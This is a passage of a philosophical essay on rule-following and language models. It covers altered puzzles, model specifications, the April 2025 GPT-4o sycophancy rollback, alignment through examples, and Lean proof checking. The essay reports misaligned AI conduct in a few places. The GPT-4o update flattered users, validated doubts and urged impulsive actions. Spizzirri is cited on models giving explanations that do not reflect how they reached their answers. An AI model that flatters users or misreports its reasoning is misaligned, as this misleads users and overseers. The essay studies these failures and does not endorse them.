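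In a 1998 book, Collins and Martin Kusch, the defender of meaning finitism, distinguish actions that can be repeated with the same movements from actions that must vary with the situation. A soldier who repeats the movements of a salute has saluted again. But someone who greets a friend with exactly the same words ten times in a morning hasn't greeted her ten times, and she will think he is joking or unwell. The models treated the altered Monty Hall problem like a salute, repeating the answer to the original puzzle.

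### Overshadowing

Collins and Thorne use "overshadowing" for what happens when so much has been written about a topic, and with so much agreement, that a model gives the standard answer even after a small change has made that answer absurd. They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. It gave a plan with several crossings, taken from the old puzzle in which the farmer also has a wolf and a cabbage.

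*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a similar effect in models trained from scratch on artificial data, which let the researchers control how often each fact appeared. Frequent facts tended to displace rarer ones in what the models wrote.

So Collins and Thorne can explain a model's failure by saying that people have written too little about the question or too much about a similar one. They note that either explanation could fit the apocalypse puzzle. If a model later succeeds, they can say that the written record has caught up. This makes their theory hard to test with a single puzzle.

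Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. They gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

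| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About nine out of ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Overshadowing predicts this pattern, and a general weakness at reasoning would not produce it.

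If similar wording makes two questions the same, a model that answers "the horse is called Sunday" when the cowboy leaves on Monday has gone on in the same way. People judge the questions to be different because they attend to what each one means. As with Wittgenstein's pupil, the new case resembles the old ones in some respect by either standard.

### Do later models still fail?

The models that answered the apocalypse puzzle are now about 20 months old. Collins and Thorne expected newer models to handle it within a year or two, once people had discussed it in print, so a retest with the same wording would show little. Tests with other altered puzzles are more informative.

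Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) happened to use one that closely resembles it in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*. There are three doors, with a car behind one and a sheep behind each of the others. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to have it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens one of the other doors, always one with a sheep behind it, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

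If the contestant's first choice was the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host was bound to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the ordinary sheep, he would have had to reveal the golden one, so what happened rules this out. If it was the car (1/3), he would have revealed the ordinary sheep half the time. The chance that the golden sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3,

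and the contestant should not switch. Here the puzzle states what the contestant wants, so "switch" is plainly wrong. Several of the 16 configurations tested, which included versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, still gave it as their answer. Across 20 counterintuitive problems the average score was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on textbook exercises. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned on, scored 0.84.

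Reasoning affects performance, and Fascendini and colleagues tested their nine models without it. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of the riddles right across both kinds, so the weakness varied between models.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions that hide an obstacle among irrelevant numbers. The title refers to a question about someone who wants to wash a car and lives 50 metres from the car wash. Models advised walking because it is so close. The best of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of 1,145 questions. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had kept the questions that made a strong model fail. GLM-5.1 noticed the obstacle but went ahead anyway in 44% of cases. In cases of this kind, the researchers could often get a model to state the relevant fact by asking about it without the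 distracting task, so the knowledge was available to the model but did not govern its answer.

By late 2026 the best models rarely fail on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, in families of four related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and most of the errors across the 18 models tested involved reading images. When a model had to succeed on all four tries within a family, the top five averaged 85.8%. Random errors would explain most of this drop, since a model that failed 3% of tries at random would pass only about 88.5% of families.

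Results on trick questions are similar. SimpleBench contains over 200 trick questions and other everyday problems. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, just below the 83.7% average of nine people. Tabbit, a website that summarises such rankings, has since reported 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Overshadowing was therefore still common in models from the first half of 2026, at least when they answered without reasoning first, though the best current models mostly avoid it in simple cases. Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail on any question nobody has discussed in writing, is too strong. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids. Collins and Thorne allow for this by saying that machines can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which everyone agrees on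 procedures and assumptions. But that concession covers much of rule-following, including all of arithmetic.

### Learning from text and growing up

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) makes the more general argument behind the experiments. He holds that human knowledge belongs to groups, and that a person acquires it by immersion, much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of the liquid around it. He argues that learning from the internet is not immersion of this kind.

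A child's socialisation begins at home, with a few people who call the same things by the same names every day. If her parents kept changing the names, calling her rattle "rattle" in the morning and "dog" in the afternoon, she would never learn to name anything. Collins speculates that this consistency also gives her the idea of truth, and with it the beginnings of a moral sense. Children later learn written language at school, and some people then join specialist groups such as gravitational-wave physicists. At each stage somebody restricts what the newcomer hears.

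A language model starts with text, as if partway through the school years, and learns from cranks as well as experts. How often an opinion appears online is a poor guide to its standing in society. Collins does not think consciousness would help. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet, and concludes that this child would not form a stable picture of the world either.

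Collins connects rule-following to what he calls "socialness", the capacity to become fluent in the ways of a culture. Someone with that fluency, he says, can follow rules in Wittgenstein's sense. He describes developers' efforts to correct a model after its initial training as retrospective socialisation, which he does not consider a substitute for an upbringing. But he allows that a machine that understood speech and recognised objects might one day have a real upbringing in a family.

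This argument works better for some words than for others. Collins himself points out that models learn to write fluent English because nearly everyone online writes it fluently. People also use "plus" consistently in writing, so a model encounters the same kind of stable use that a child encounters at home. His argument is strongest where the relevant use is unsettled, as in a dispute at the edge of physics, or unwritten, as with the laser builders' capacitor. It explains why a model might be unreliable in such cases, but gives little reason to deny that a model could learn to apply "plus" as other people do.

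### Being answerable for an answer

A different argument would exclude models no matter how well they did on the puzzles. It draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments. A physicist who tells a colleague that the fringe paper is mistaken has committed herself to that claim, and the colleague can ask for her reasons. If she has none, she loses her entitlement to make the claim, and he may trust her less next time.

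*Asymmetric Communication* applies this to language models. When a model prints the sentence "The paper is mistaken", it undertakes no commitment, and people do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether the sentence is correct, they answer for what happens if they act on it, and the sentence has no standing in their discussions unless they take it up. According to the paper, this remains true of more capable models, but forgetting it has worse consequences.

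Models do respond to challenges. A user can ask for reasons and get them, or point out an error and get a retraction. *Asymmetric Communication* answers this objection by saying that its criterion is a speaker's position, not her behaviour. To make a commitment, she must belong to a practice where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and where she bears the consequences. No test of a model's outputs could show that it has such a position, just as no display of legal skill could show that someone is a judge. The paper leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system that position.

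Collins and Thorne's experiments are irrelevant to this argument, because the models would have been no closer to membership even if all 20 had recommended keeping the goat. Collins thinks a machine would need a different upbringing to become a member, whereas on Brandom's approach people would have to treat it differently.

The weak point is the claim that rule-following is a matter of position at all. Ruth's teacher watched what she did and concluded that she could add, without giving her any position. A follower of Brandom can reply that the teacher had treated Ruth's answers as hers to defend from the start, which gave her a position before she had the skill. But *Asymmetric Communication* also relies on the premise that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it follows a rule. Baker and Hacker, who think that Crusoe could follow a rule alone, would reject that premise, and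 for them the question would again be what the system can do.

### Borrowed words

A model that does not belong to the practice might still be wrong by the practice's standard. If a model prints "Joe Weber was a botanist", most people would call the sentence false without first asking whether the model had ever undertaken a commitment.

The philosopher Steffen Koch defends this reaction with Kripke's account of names, which says that a name refers to someone because of a causal chain. People who knew Weber called him "Weber", and others picked up the name from them, until the name reached speakers who know almost nothing about him. Koch argues that such chains can run through a model's training text to its outputs. If so, the model's sentence is about Weber, and it is false because it gets the facts of his life wrong.

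A program can produce a name just as easily when the name refers to nothing. While writing his article, Collins typed a few sentences about the mountains of an invented country, "typlop grubston", and his word processor soon offered to complete the name. The name traces back only to his joke, so a statement about the country's highest mountain has nothing to be right or wrong about.

Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. A man who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new chain. It is doubtful that a model intends anything, so a defender of Koch's view has to show either that it does or that a weaker link is enough.

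Grindrod, who applied Millikan's theory to models' words, also uses an account of names that requires less of the speaker. The British philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers have dealings with the person and can recognise him. Consumers do not, but they can still refer to him by name because the producers keep the practice going. On Grindrod's approach, a model's use of "Weber" can also refer by depending on the producers, whatever we think about the model's mind.

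For Evans, consumers also rely on producers for new information about the person. Collins and Thorne say something close to this about models, which they think are getting better at librarianship while people do the original work. So their view is compatible with Grindrod's: a model may depend entirely on other people's use of a word, and that dependence may be what gives its output a standard. This account also fits the puzzle about the golden sheep. When Avena and colleagues marked "switch" as wrong, they took the word in its ordinary sense and did not need to decide whether the model belonged to the practice.

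Neither Koch's account nor Grindrod's answers Kripke's sceptic. If people's past use leaves open whether "plus" stands for addition or quaddition, the same question is open for a model that gets the word from them. Both accounts explain how a standard could pass from speakers to a model, provided the speakers have one.

Anandi Hattiangadi, who has written a book on rule-following, and Anders Schoubye deny that a model's outputs mean anything. A well-known example from Hilary Putnam illustrates how familiar-looking words might lack meaning. An ant crawling across the sand happens to trace the words "Winston Churchill". Putnam thinks the ant has not referred to Churchill, since it has never had anything to do with him. A model does have a connection to Churchill, because its training text came from people who were writing about him, and it would not have produced his name without them. Koch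 and Grindrod disagree with their opponents largely over whether this connection is enough to give the model's words meaning.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "Joe Weber was a botanist" is not a false statement when a model prints it. Anyone who reads it in the ordinary way and believes it will still have a false belief. An engineer can still mark it as a bad output, because people rely on the model for sentences that are true on that ordinary reading. The engineer would then be judging the output by the same kind of standard we apply to the reading on a broken thermometer.

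Leighton holds that whether a model's words have meaning depends on the framework one chooses. This may explain why philosophers who agree about how models work can disagree so completely about whether their words mean anything. Koch starts with causal chains, while a follower of Brandom starts with commitments, and a model has much more of the first than of the second. But the frameworks' answers aren't equally good for every purpose. A reader needs to know what a printed sentence's words refer to in order to judge whether it is true, and who made a commitment in order to decide who must answer for it.

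### When models agree with one another

So far, people have set the standard. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported an experiment in Science Advances that raises the possibility of models setting their own.

They formed groups of between 24 and 200 agents, each a language model with instructions and a short memory of its own recent rounds. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list, such as a letter of the alphabet. Both gained points if the names matched; otherwise, both lost points and saw each other's choice. The agents could not see the group as a whole and were not told to reach agreement across it, but the groups still settled on a single name. This happened with all four models tested, three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old by now.

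Two further findings suggest that the agreement was more than a preference built into each model. Groups tended to favour certain names even when agents tested individually showed no such bias. And when the researchers added agents that always used a different name, a large enough minority of them could bring the whole group over to it.

This is a regularity, and in one sense a convention, since each agent did best by choosing what the others chose. On a view like Horwich's, where a community's dispositions determine what its words mean, it might even be the start of a shared meaning. But it lacks several things that collectivists look for.

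When two agents chose different names, both lost the same number of points. The game did not treat either as mistaken, even if 199 agents had settled on Q and only one chose M. By contrast, when Ruth and her brother disagree about 19 + 19, both assume that someone has made an error, and one of them eventually accepts the correction. In addition, the experimenters imposed the penalty, and an agent had a reason to change its choice only because its instructions told it to earn points. Gilbert's account of social rules requires members who criticise one another and believe they are entitled to each other's conformity.

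The groups that changed their name show the same gap. If a minority pressures a group into moving from Q to M, neither name was ever wrong; the members only changed what they did. The same is true of some human conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, but drivers blame someone who uses the wrong side.

The naming game also never presents a new case. Once everyone says Q, an agent only has to say Q again, whereas a rule for "vehicle" or "plus" has to cover cases that have not come up. A closer test would have agents agree on how to sort some objects into two kinds, and then show them an object that fits either kind equally well. If they disagreed, the researchers could see whether an agent gave a reason that appealed to the earlier cases, and whether another ever held out against the majority because it found that reason better. Agents that merely drifted towards the most common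 answer would have found a new regularity. If they argued about which answer the earlier cases supported, collectivists would find it harder to say what was missing, though on Brandom's approach it would still matter whether the outcome had consequences for the agents themselves.

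## Written rules for a released model and the correction of its mistakes

Companies that sell language models write documents with rules for how a model should respond to requests, whereas the agents in the naming game had no written rule to apply. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. Both consist of ordinary sentences, which the developers want a network to follow in conversations nobody foresaw.

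### How the documents enter training

OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec rather than programming it into them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. After fine-tuning a model on ideal responses, developers rate the model's own answers and train it towards the highly rated ones. They rate answers not only on agreement with the Model Spec but also on correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

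Written principles have a more direct role in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced. As Spizzirri explains in *The Specification Trap* (2026), the model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the rewritten versions. Spizzirri doubts that this teaches the model what the principles mean, because the training shows it only which revisions count as compliant.

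*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges a similar risk. A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as the bracket networks did.

No such document can list every case, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then from developers who build products on the model, then from users, and finally guidelines that are easily overridden. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. If an instruction is unclear, the model should consider what the person was trying to achieve. OpenAI compares the document to a national constitution, which needs later rulings to cover cases it didn't anticipate.

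Spizzirri thinks a constitution for a model leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify which matters more when the two conflict, so the model still has to resolve the conflict in each case.

### A letter dated 31 June

One heading in the Model Spec is a short rule, "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions." Suppose a tenant asks a model to translate a letter to her landlord from Portuguese into English without changing anything. The letter says she will move out on 31 June, a date that does not exist.

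The model could keep "31 June", because she told it to change nothing. It could also write "30 June", because she wants a letter her landlord can act on and presumably didn't mean for it to preserve a mistake. Both are defensible ways to apply the rule, and either translation could include a note about the date.

The Model Spec also has a rule that, when a request may contain a mistake, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before it takes "any potentially costly actions". It is unclear whether writing "30 June" in a draft is "costly". The tenant can correct the draft without any loss, but if she meant 1 July and sends it unread, the change might cause a dispute about rent. OpenAI could define "costly", but someone would then have to apply the words in the definition.

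Wittgenstein describes this regress in the *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who fetches building stones by looking up written signs in a table and has learned to read straight across from each sign to the picture beside it. A teacher could add horizontal arrows to show this, but other arrows could send the reader diagonally down to the next picture, and the reader would have to interpret any arrows too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule, or going against it, from case to case.

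Adding examples doesn't stop the regress either. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the Model Spec approves an answer that preserves a child's belief, since a parent may be listening with a child. If another user asks whether the Loch Ness monster is real, a model could take the tooth fairy example to cover any belief that delights children, or only those that parents deliberately encourage.

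Someone must also judge whether a reworded rule keeps its original meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a program trained to revise rules. People checked its revisions, scoring each one 1 if they thought it mostly preserved the original meaning and −1 if they thought it significantly changed it.

For the model, trained habit ends the regress of interpretations. A model may reason for a page about the tenant's wishes, but at some point it writes "30 June" without interpreting anything further. That doesn't make the date correct, since a model with different training could have written "31 June" in the same way.

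The people who rate answers help to form the habit, but they are also applying guidelines and may disagree. OpenAI has the authority to overrule them. It could settle the tenant's case by deciding that a translation should always keep the user's dates. But the next letter may contain a wrong postcode, and the ruling helps there only if people share habits of judgement that lead them to interpret it in roughly the same way. If raters or automated judges have such habits, they should usually agree about whether an answer complies.

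### Twelve models and three judges

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured this kind of agreement on deliberately difficult requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a request whose answer could not fully satisfy both values. Other versions of the request favoured one value or the other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would certainly halve its computing costs, with no caveats.

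The researchers ended up with more than 410,000 requests and concentrated on a varied set of about 300,000. They gave these to twelve models, five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. For example, if six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the disagreement would be 1.5, the level that Zhang and colleagues counted as high.

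At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Each judge received the whole Spec, a request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A majority vote decided whether the answer passed. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

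| Requests | All five answers passed | All five answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

One would expect at least one of five varied answers to comply. When all five failed, Zhang and colleagues often found that the document was at fault. In some cases, giving the information broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. In others, the rules were too coarse. When a user asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges passed them all.

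The judges did not agree very closely. On 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the answers, or 72.3% on average. But judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

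It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. The model wrote a detailed outline that left out both. The o3 judge passed the outline because it contained no scientific falsehoods. The Claude judge marked it as a failure, reasoning that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both judges applied the same passages but disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, a question people also argue over.

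These figures don't measure how often the Model Spec is unclear in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to make values conflict. OpenAI may also have trained some of its models on an earlier version of the document than the one the judges read. All three judges were models, and human experts might have agreed at a different rate. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a long, careful text can produce uniform judgements by itself.

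### Guide dogs and squawking parrots

Models agree with people much better on short rules that have a single stated purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) used four such rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes in a home and no shooting wild animals. The restaurant's rule, for instance, was meant to stop pets from disturbing customers. Each rule came with four cases, including some in which its wording and its purpose led to different verdicts.

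| Breaks the wording? | Breaks the purpose? | Published case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An unruly dog | A noisy dog |
| Yes | No | A blind man's guide dog | A well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | A naughty monkey | A squawking parrot |
| No | No | Dinner with colleagues | Lunch with a friend |

The published cases had been online for years, so a model might have memorised how people responded to them. The researchers therefore wrote the new cases after the training cut-offs of the four models in their first study, versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. They asked 115 people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule, and collected the same rating from 240 runs of each model.

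Both the wording and the purpose affected the answers of the people and of every model. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases than in the published ones, which the researchers had not predicted. Its estimated effect fell from 3.08 to 2.78, and all four models shifted in the same direction. The models could not have copied this shift from published results, because nobody had yet tested people on the new cases.

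Nunes and colleagues then tried four newer and mostly smaller models, changing the system prompt and reversing the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.78). By then the new cases were also online, so this study tests whether the match survives these changes, not whether it extends to cases the models couldn't have seen.

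This is good evidence that the models were not just recalling answers. But a service dog is similar to a guide dog, and the new cases kept the four old rules and the same pattern of wording and purpose. The electric scooter at the park gate would be a harder test, since people disagree about whether the wording covers it.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's did. The average standard deviation of people's ratings for a case was 1.16, about twice the figure for GPT-4o or Claude 3, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's randomness to match people as closely as possible. Running a model 240 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than like polling a community, and it can hide that people disagree about a case.

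People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, while people who have to wait 15 seconds give more weight to its wording. In a further experiment, Nunes and colleagues gave models the same time limits as text, which did not affect how long the models processed a question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave the same pattern of answers under both limits. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 changed some answers, and some of Claude's changes went in the opposite direction from people's. Nunes and colleagues count ignoring the time limit as the more competent response. This seems right, and it means they do not treat agreement with people as the only standard of correctness.

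### The withdrawal of a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether a model already in use had gone wrong. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version praised users' ideas uncritically, and OpenAI later admitted that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

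OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update did well on the usual tests, though none of them measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

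By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore fixed the immediate problem without retraining the faulty model.

### Correction or a new rule

Whether OpenAI corrected a mistake depends on what its rule was before the update. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appealed to principles in the Model Spec. In a copy on Longterm Wiki, the statement's link leads to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the version dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. By that written rule, the flattering answers were already wrong when the model gave them.

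But OpenAI also said in the same statement that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models *how to apply* the Model Spec's principles. If users' approval helps determine what counts as applying a principle, then perhaps the flattering model was applying "be supportive" as users wanted, and OpenAI overruled them with a stricter rule.

It is more plausible that OpenAI misread the clicks. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but they may not have found it honest, since people can enjoy a compliment they know to be flattery. Expert testers also had doubts before the launch, which suggests that people familiar with the rule could notice the departure from it. The withdrawal therefore looks like the correction of a mistake.

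Other changes have added new rules. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could leave users isolated or emotionally dependent on a model. A model trained on an earlier version did not break that section, although it may have broken others.

Retraining would look the same whether the developers were removing an old fault or teaching a new rule. In both cases they would rate answers differently and adjust the weights. Ruth herself accepted that 28 had been a mistake, but with a model, the evidence of an earlier standard lies mostly outside the weights, in the document, the testers' reactions and what the developers were trying to do.

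Nor did everyone who objected have the same kind of standing. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the withdrawal followed widespread reports and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. None of them could change the model. OpenAI could, and it could also have deleted the rule against sycophancy and kept the update. But it could not have made the answers unflattering by announcing that they were, because "flattering" is an ordinary English word and any competent speaker can judge whether it applies. Users therefore had the standing to say that the model had broken the rule, and OpenAI had the standing to decide whether to keep the rule. (A meaning finitist would add that the complaints helped to settle what the rule required.)

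Users cannot change a rule by arguing with the model. The Model Spec directs models to generally refuse to debate how higher-level instructions apply to what they are doing. This protects against people who try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but it also means that a good objection can affect a rule only if it reaches someone at OpenAI.

### Frozen weights and a moving practice

A released model's weights stay fixed while the written rules for it change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025, and again on 18 August 2026. The October version instructs a model to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones, whereas the park warden had to keep up with the council's changes.

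OpenAI also writes the document to be up to about three months ahead of its models' behavior. An answer that breaks the current text may therefore come from a model that has not yet been trained on it. Whether that answer is a mistake depends on which version of the document one judges it by.

A model with frozen weights can still follow a new rule. The change to GPT-4o's system prompt altered its behaviour within hours, and a model given the council's latest decision in its input could apply that decision to the next scooter. But someone first has to notice that the practice has changed and put the change into words.

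Sometimes a rule omits a distinction that nobody has words for yet. Spizzirri describes a model trained to be transparent at a time when this meant explaining its reasoning clearly. Later models can produce clear explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers. People then have to distinguish a clear explanation from a faithful one, and the original rule does not specify which matters.

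### Teaching rules by their use

In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) treat the whole problem of getting machines to do what people want as one of following rules. They hold that people follow rules in similar ways because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. Machines lack this background and execute commands by formal steps, so they can carry out an instruction in ways no person would expect.

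One remedy is to make people's instructions more precise, for example by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think this helps, but current autonomous systems are too complex for complete proofs, and programmers differ in how they expect a machine to follow a command.

They are equally doubtful about patching rules one at a time. Suppose an owner tells her machine to pack as many oranges as possible into a container, and it crushes them. She can add a rule against crushing, or list everything else she wants, such as keeping the juice inside the skin. Either way, the machine may sacrifice something she did not think to mention.

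Their own proposal starts from Wittgenstein's idea that a rule's meaning lies in its use. They say developers should show a system how people follow an instruction in many natural settings. The examples and the development teams should come from varied backgrounds, because programmers tend to assume that others share their expectations. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most people preferred sparing humans to animals, but preferences about sparing women differed between groups of countries.

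This advice about training is sensible and fits the finding that a model's earlier learning affects what it learns from new examples. But the contrast between people and machines is too sharp for language models. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested weighed a rule's purpose against its wording, though nobody had given them a formula.

Spizzirri's argument covers alignment methods in general, including this proposal. Examples of use record what people do, and no number of them entails what a system ought to do. Updating the examples does not solve this, because each new set still describes behaviour and may be out of date once the system has changed how people live. Spizzirri concludes that training systems towards any fixed statement or model of human values can make them behave well in familiar conditions, but cannot by itself produce reliable alignment as they become more capable.

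Part of this argument would also imply that children never learn what they ought to do, since they too learn from finitely many examples of what people do. Wittgenstein did not draw that conclusion. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya could also reply that they define alignment as matching performance, and that better examples can improve the match.

The objection is harder to answer where people's practices conflict. If one group of countries strongly prefers to spare women in a crash and another does not, more, and more varied, examples will describe the disagreement more accurately, but the car still has to steer one way. The developer has to decide which group's practice to train it on, or whether to use neither.

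## Mathematical proofs written by models and checked by computer

Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a step in a proof is correct, whereas people in different countries disagree about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and he counts this agreement as part of the framework that language depends on. Language models now write proofs, and some are too long for anyone to read.

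### Why a reliable model might not be enough

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof from a language model can never give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. By proper justification they mean more than good evidence. For example, the Miller–Rabin test can show that a large number is prime with as high a probability as anyone likes. Mathematicians use the test but don't count its results as proofs, even though a long human proof may be more likely to contain an error, so reliability can't be what makes something a proof.

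They then argue that a model, which learns from finitely many examples, may have learned something like quus instead of addition. The difference could appear even with small numbers. For example, no record of correct proofs rules out a model that treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it treats it as 5.

Tanswell and Berg assume that language models don't follow rules at all, and ask whether a mathematician can rely on a model's next output. This is closer to Hume's problem of induction than to Kripke's question of what makes a use of a symbol correct, which they leave aside. Human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they seldom diverge. Tanswell and Berg compare a language model to an alien intelligence, and point out that models already fail in ways nobody can predict.

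A mathematician could check each proof instead of trusting the model. Tanswell and Berg reply that this makes the mathematician a "reverse centaur", a term from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the thinking and the person watches for its mistakes, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. People are bad at this, and they get worse as the mistakes become rarer. Mathematicians also seem to check a colleague's proof partly by looking at its overall idea, and they trust the routine passages because no competent colleague would get those wrong. A model might get them wrong in prose that sounds just as confident.

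In an account that skybrian reposted on a page of links, a mathematician reports reading through an AI-written document without noticing that it described a standard construction wrongly. An AI system caught the error. When someone later sent a 12-page AI-written counterexample, the mathematician refused to read it and asked for a version that a computer could check, which arrived four hours later.

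Tanswell and Berg don't think computer checking solves the problem either. A checking program needs a proof in a formal language, so a model first has to translate the ordinary proof. If the program rejects the translation, the original may still be sound, because a small translation error is enough to cause the rejection. If the program accepts it, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. Someone would have to read the formal proof to find out, and would be a reverse centaur again.

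### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that one large part of Lean expands the shortcuts in a proof into very small steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks those steps one at a time.

Suppose a step derives B from two earlier results, "A" and "if A, then B". The kernel checks that the proof has established both results and that A is the same in both. Each chain of steps must start from definitions, axioms or theorems that the kernel has already accepted, and the last step must yield exactly the statement the author set out to prove.

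Lean defines addition of whole numbers by the two lines given earlier, a + 0 = a and a + s(b) = s(a + b). To check that 68 + 57 = 125, the kernel can apply the second line 57 times and the first line once, which gives the number 57 places after 68. If a model that had learned quus submitted a proof that 68 + 57 = 5, the kernel would reject it, because the definition doesn't give 5. It would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on the 1389th line for the same reason. The model could instead define quus and prove that 68 quus 57 = 5. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the statement is true of quus.

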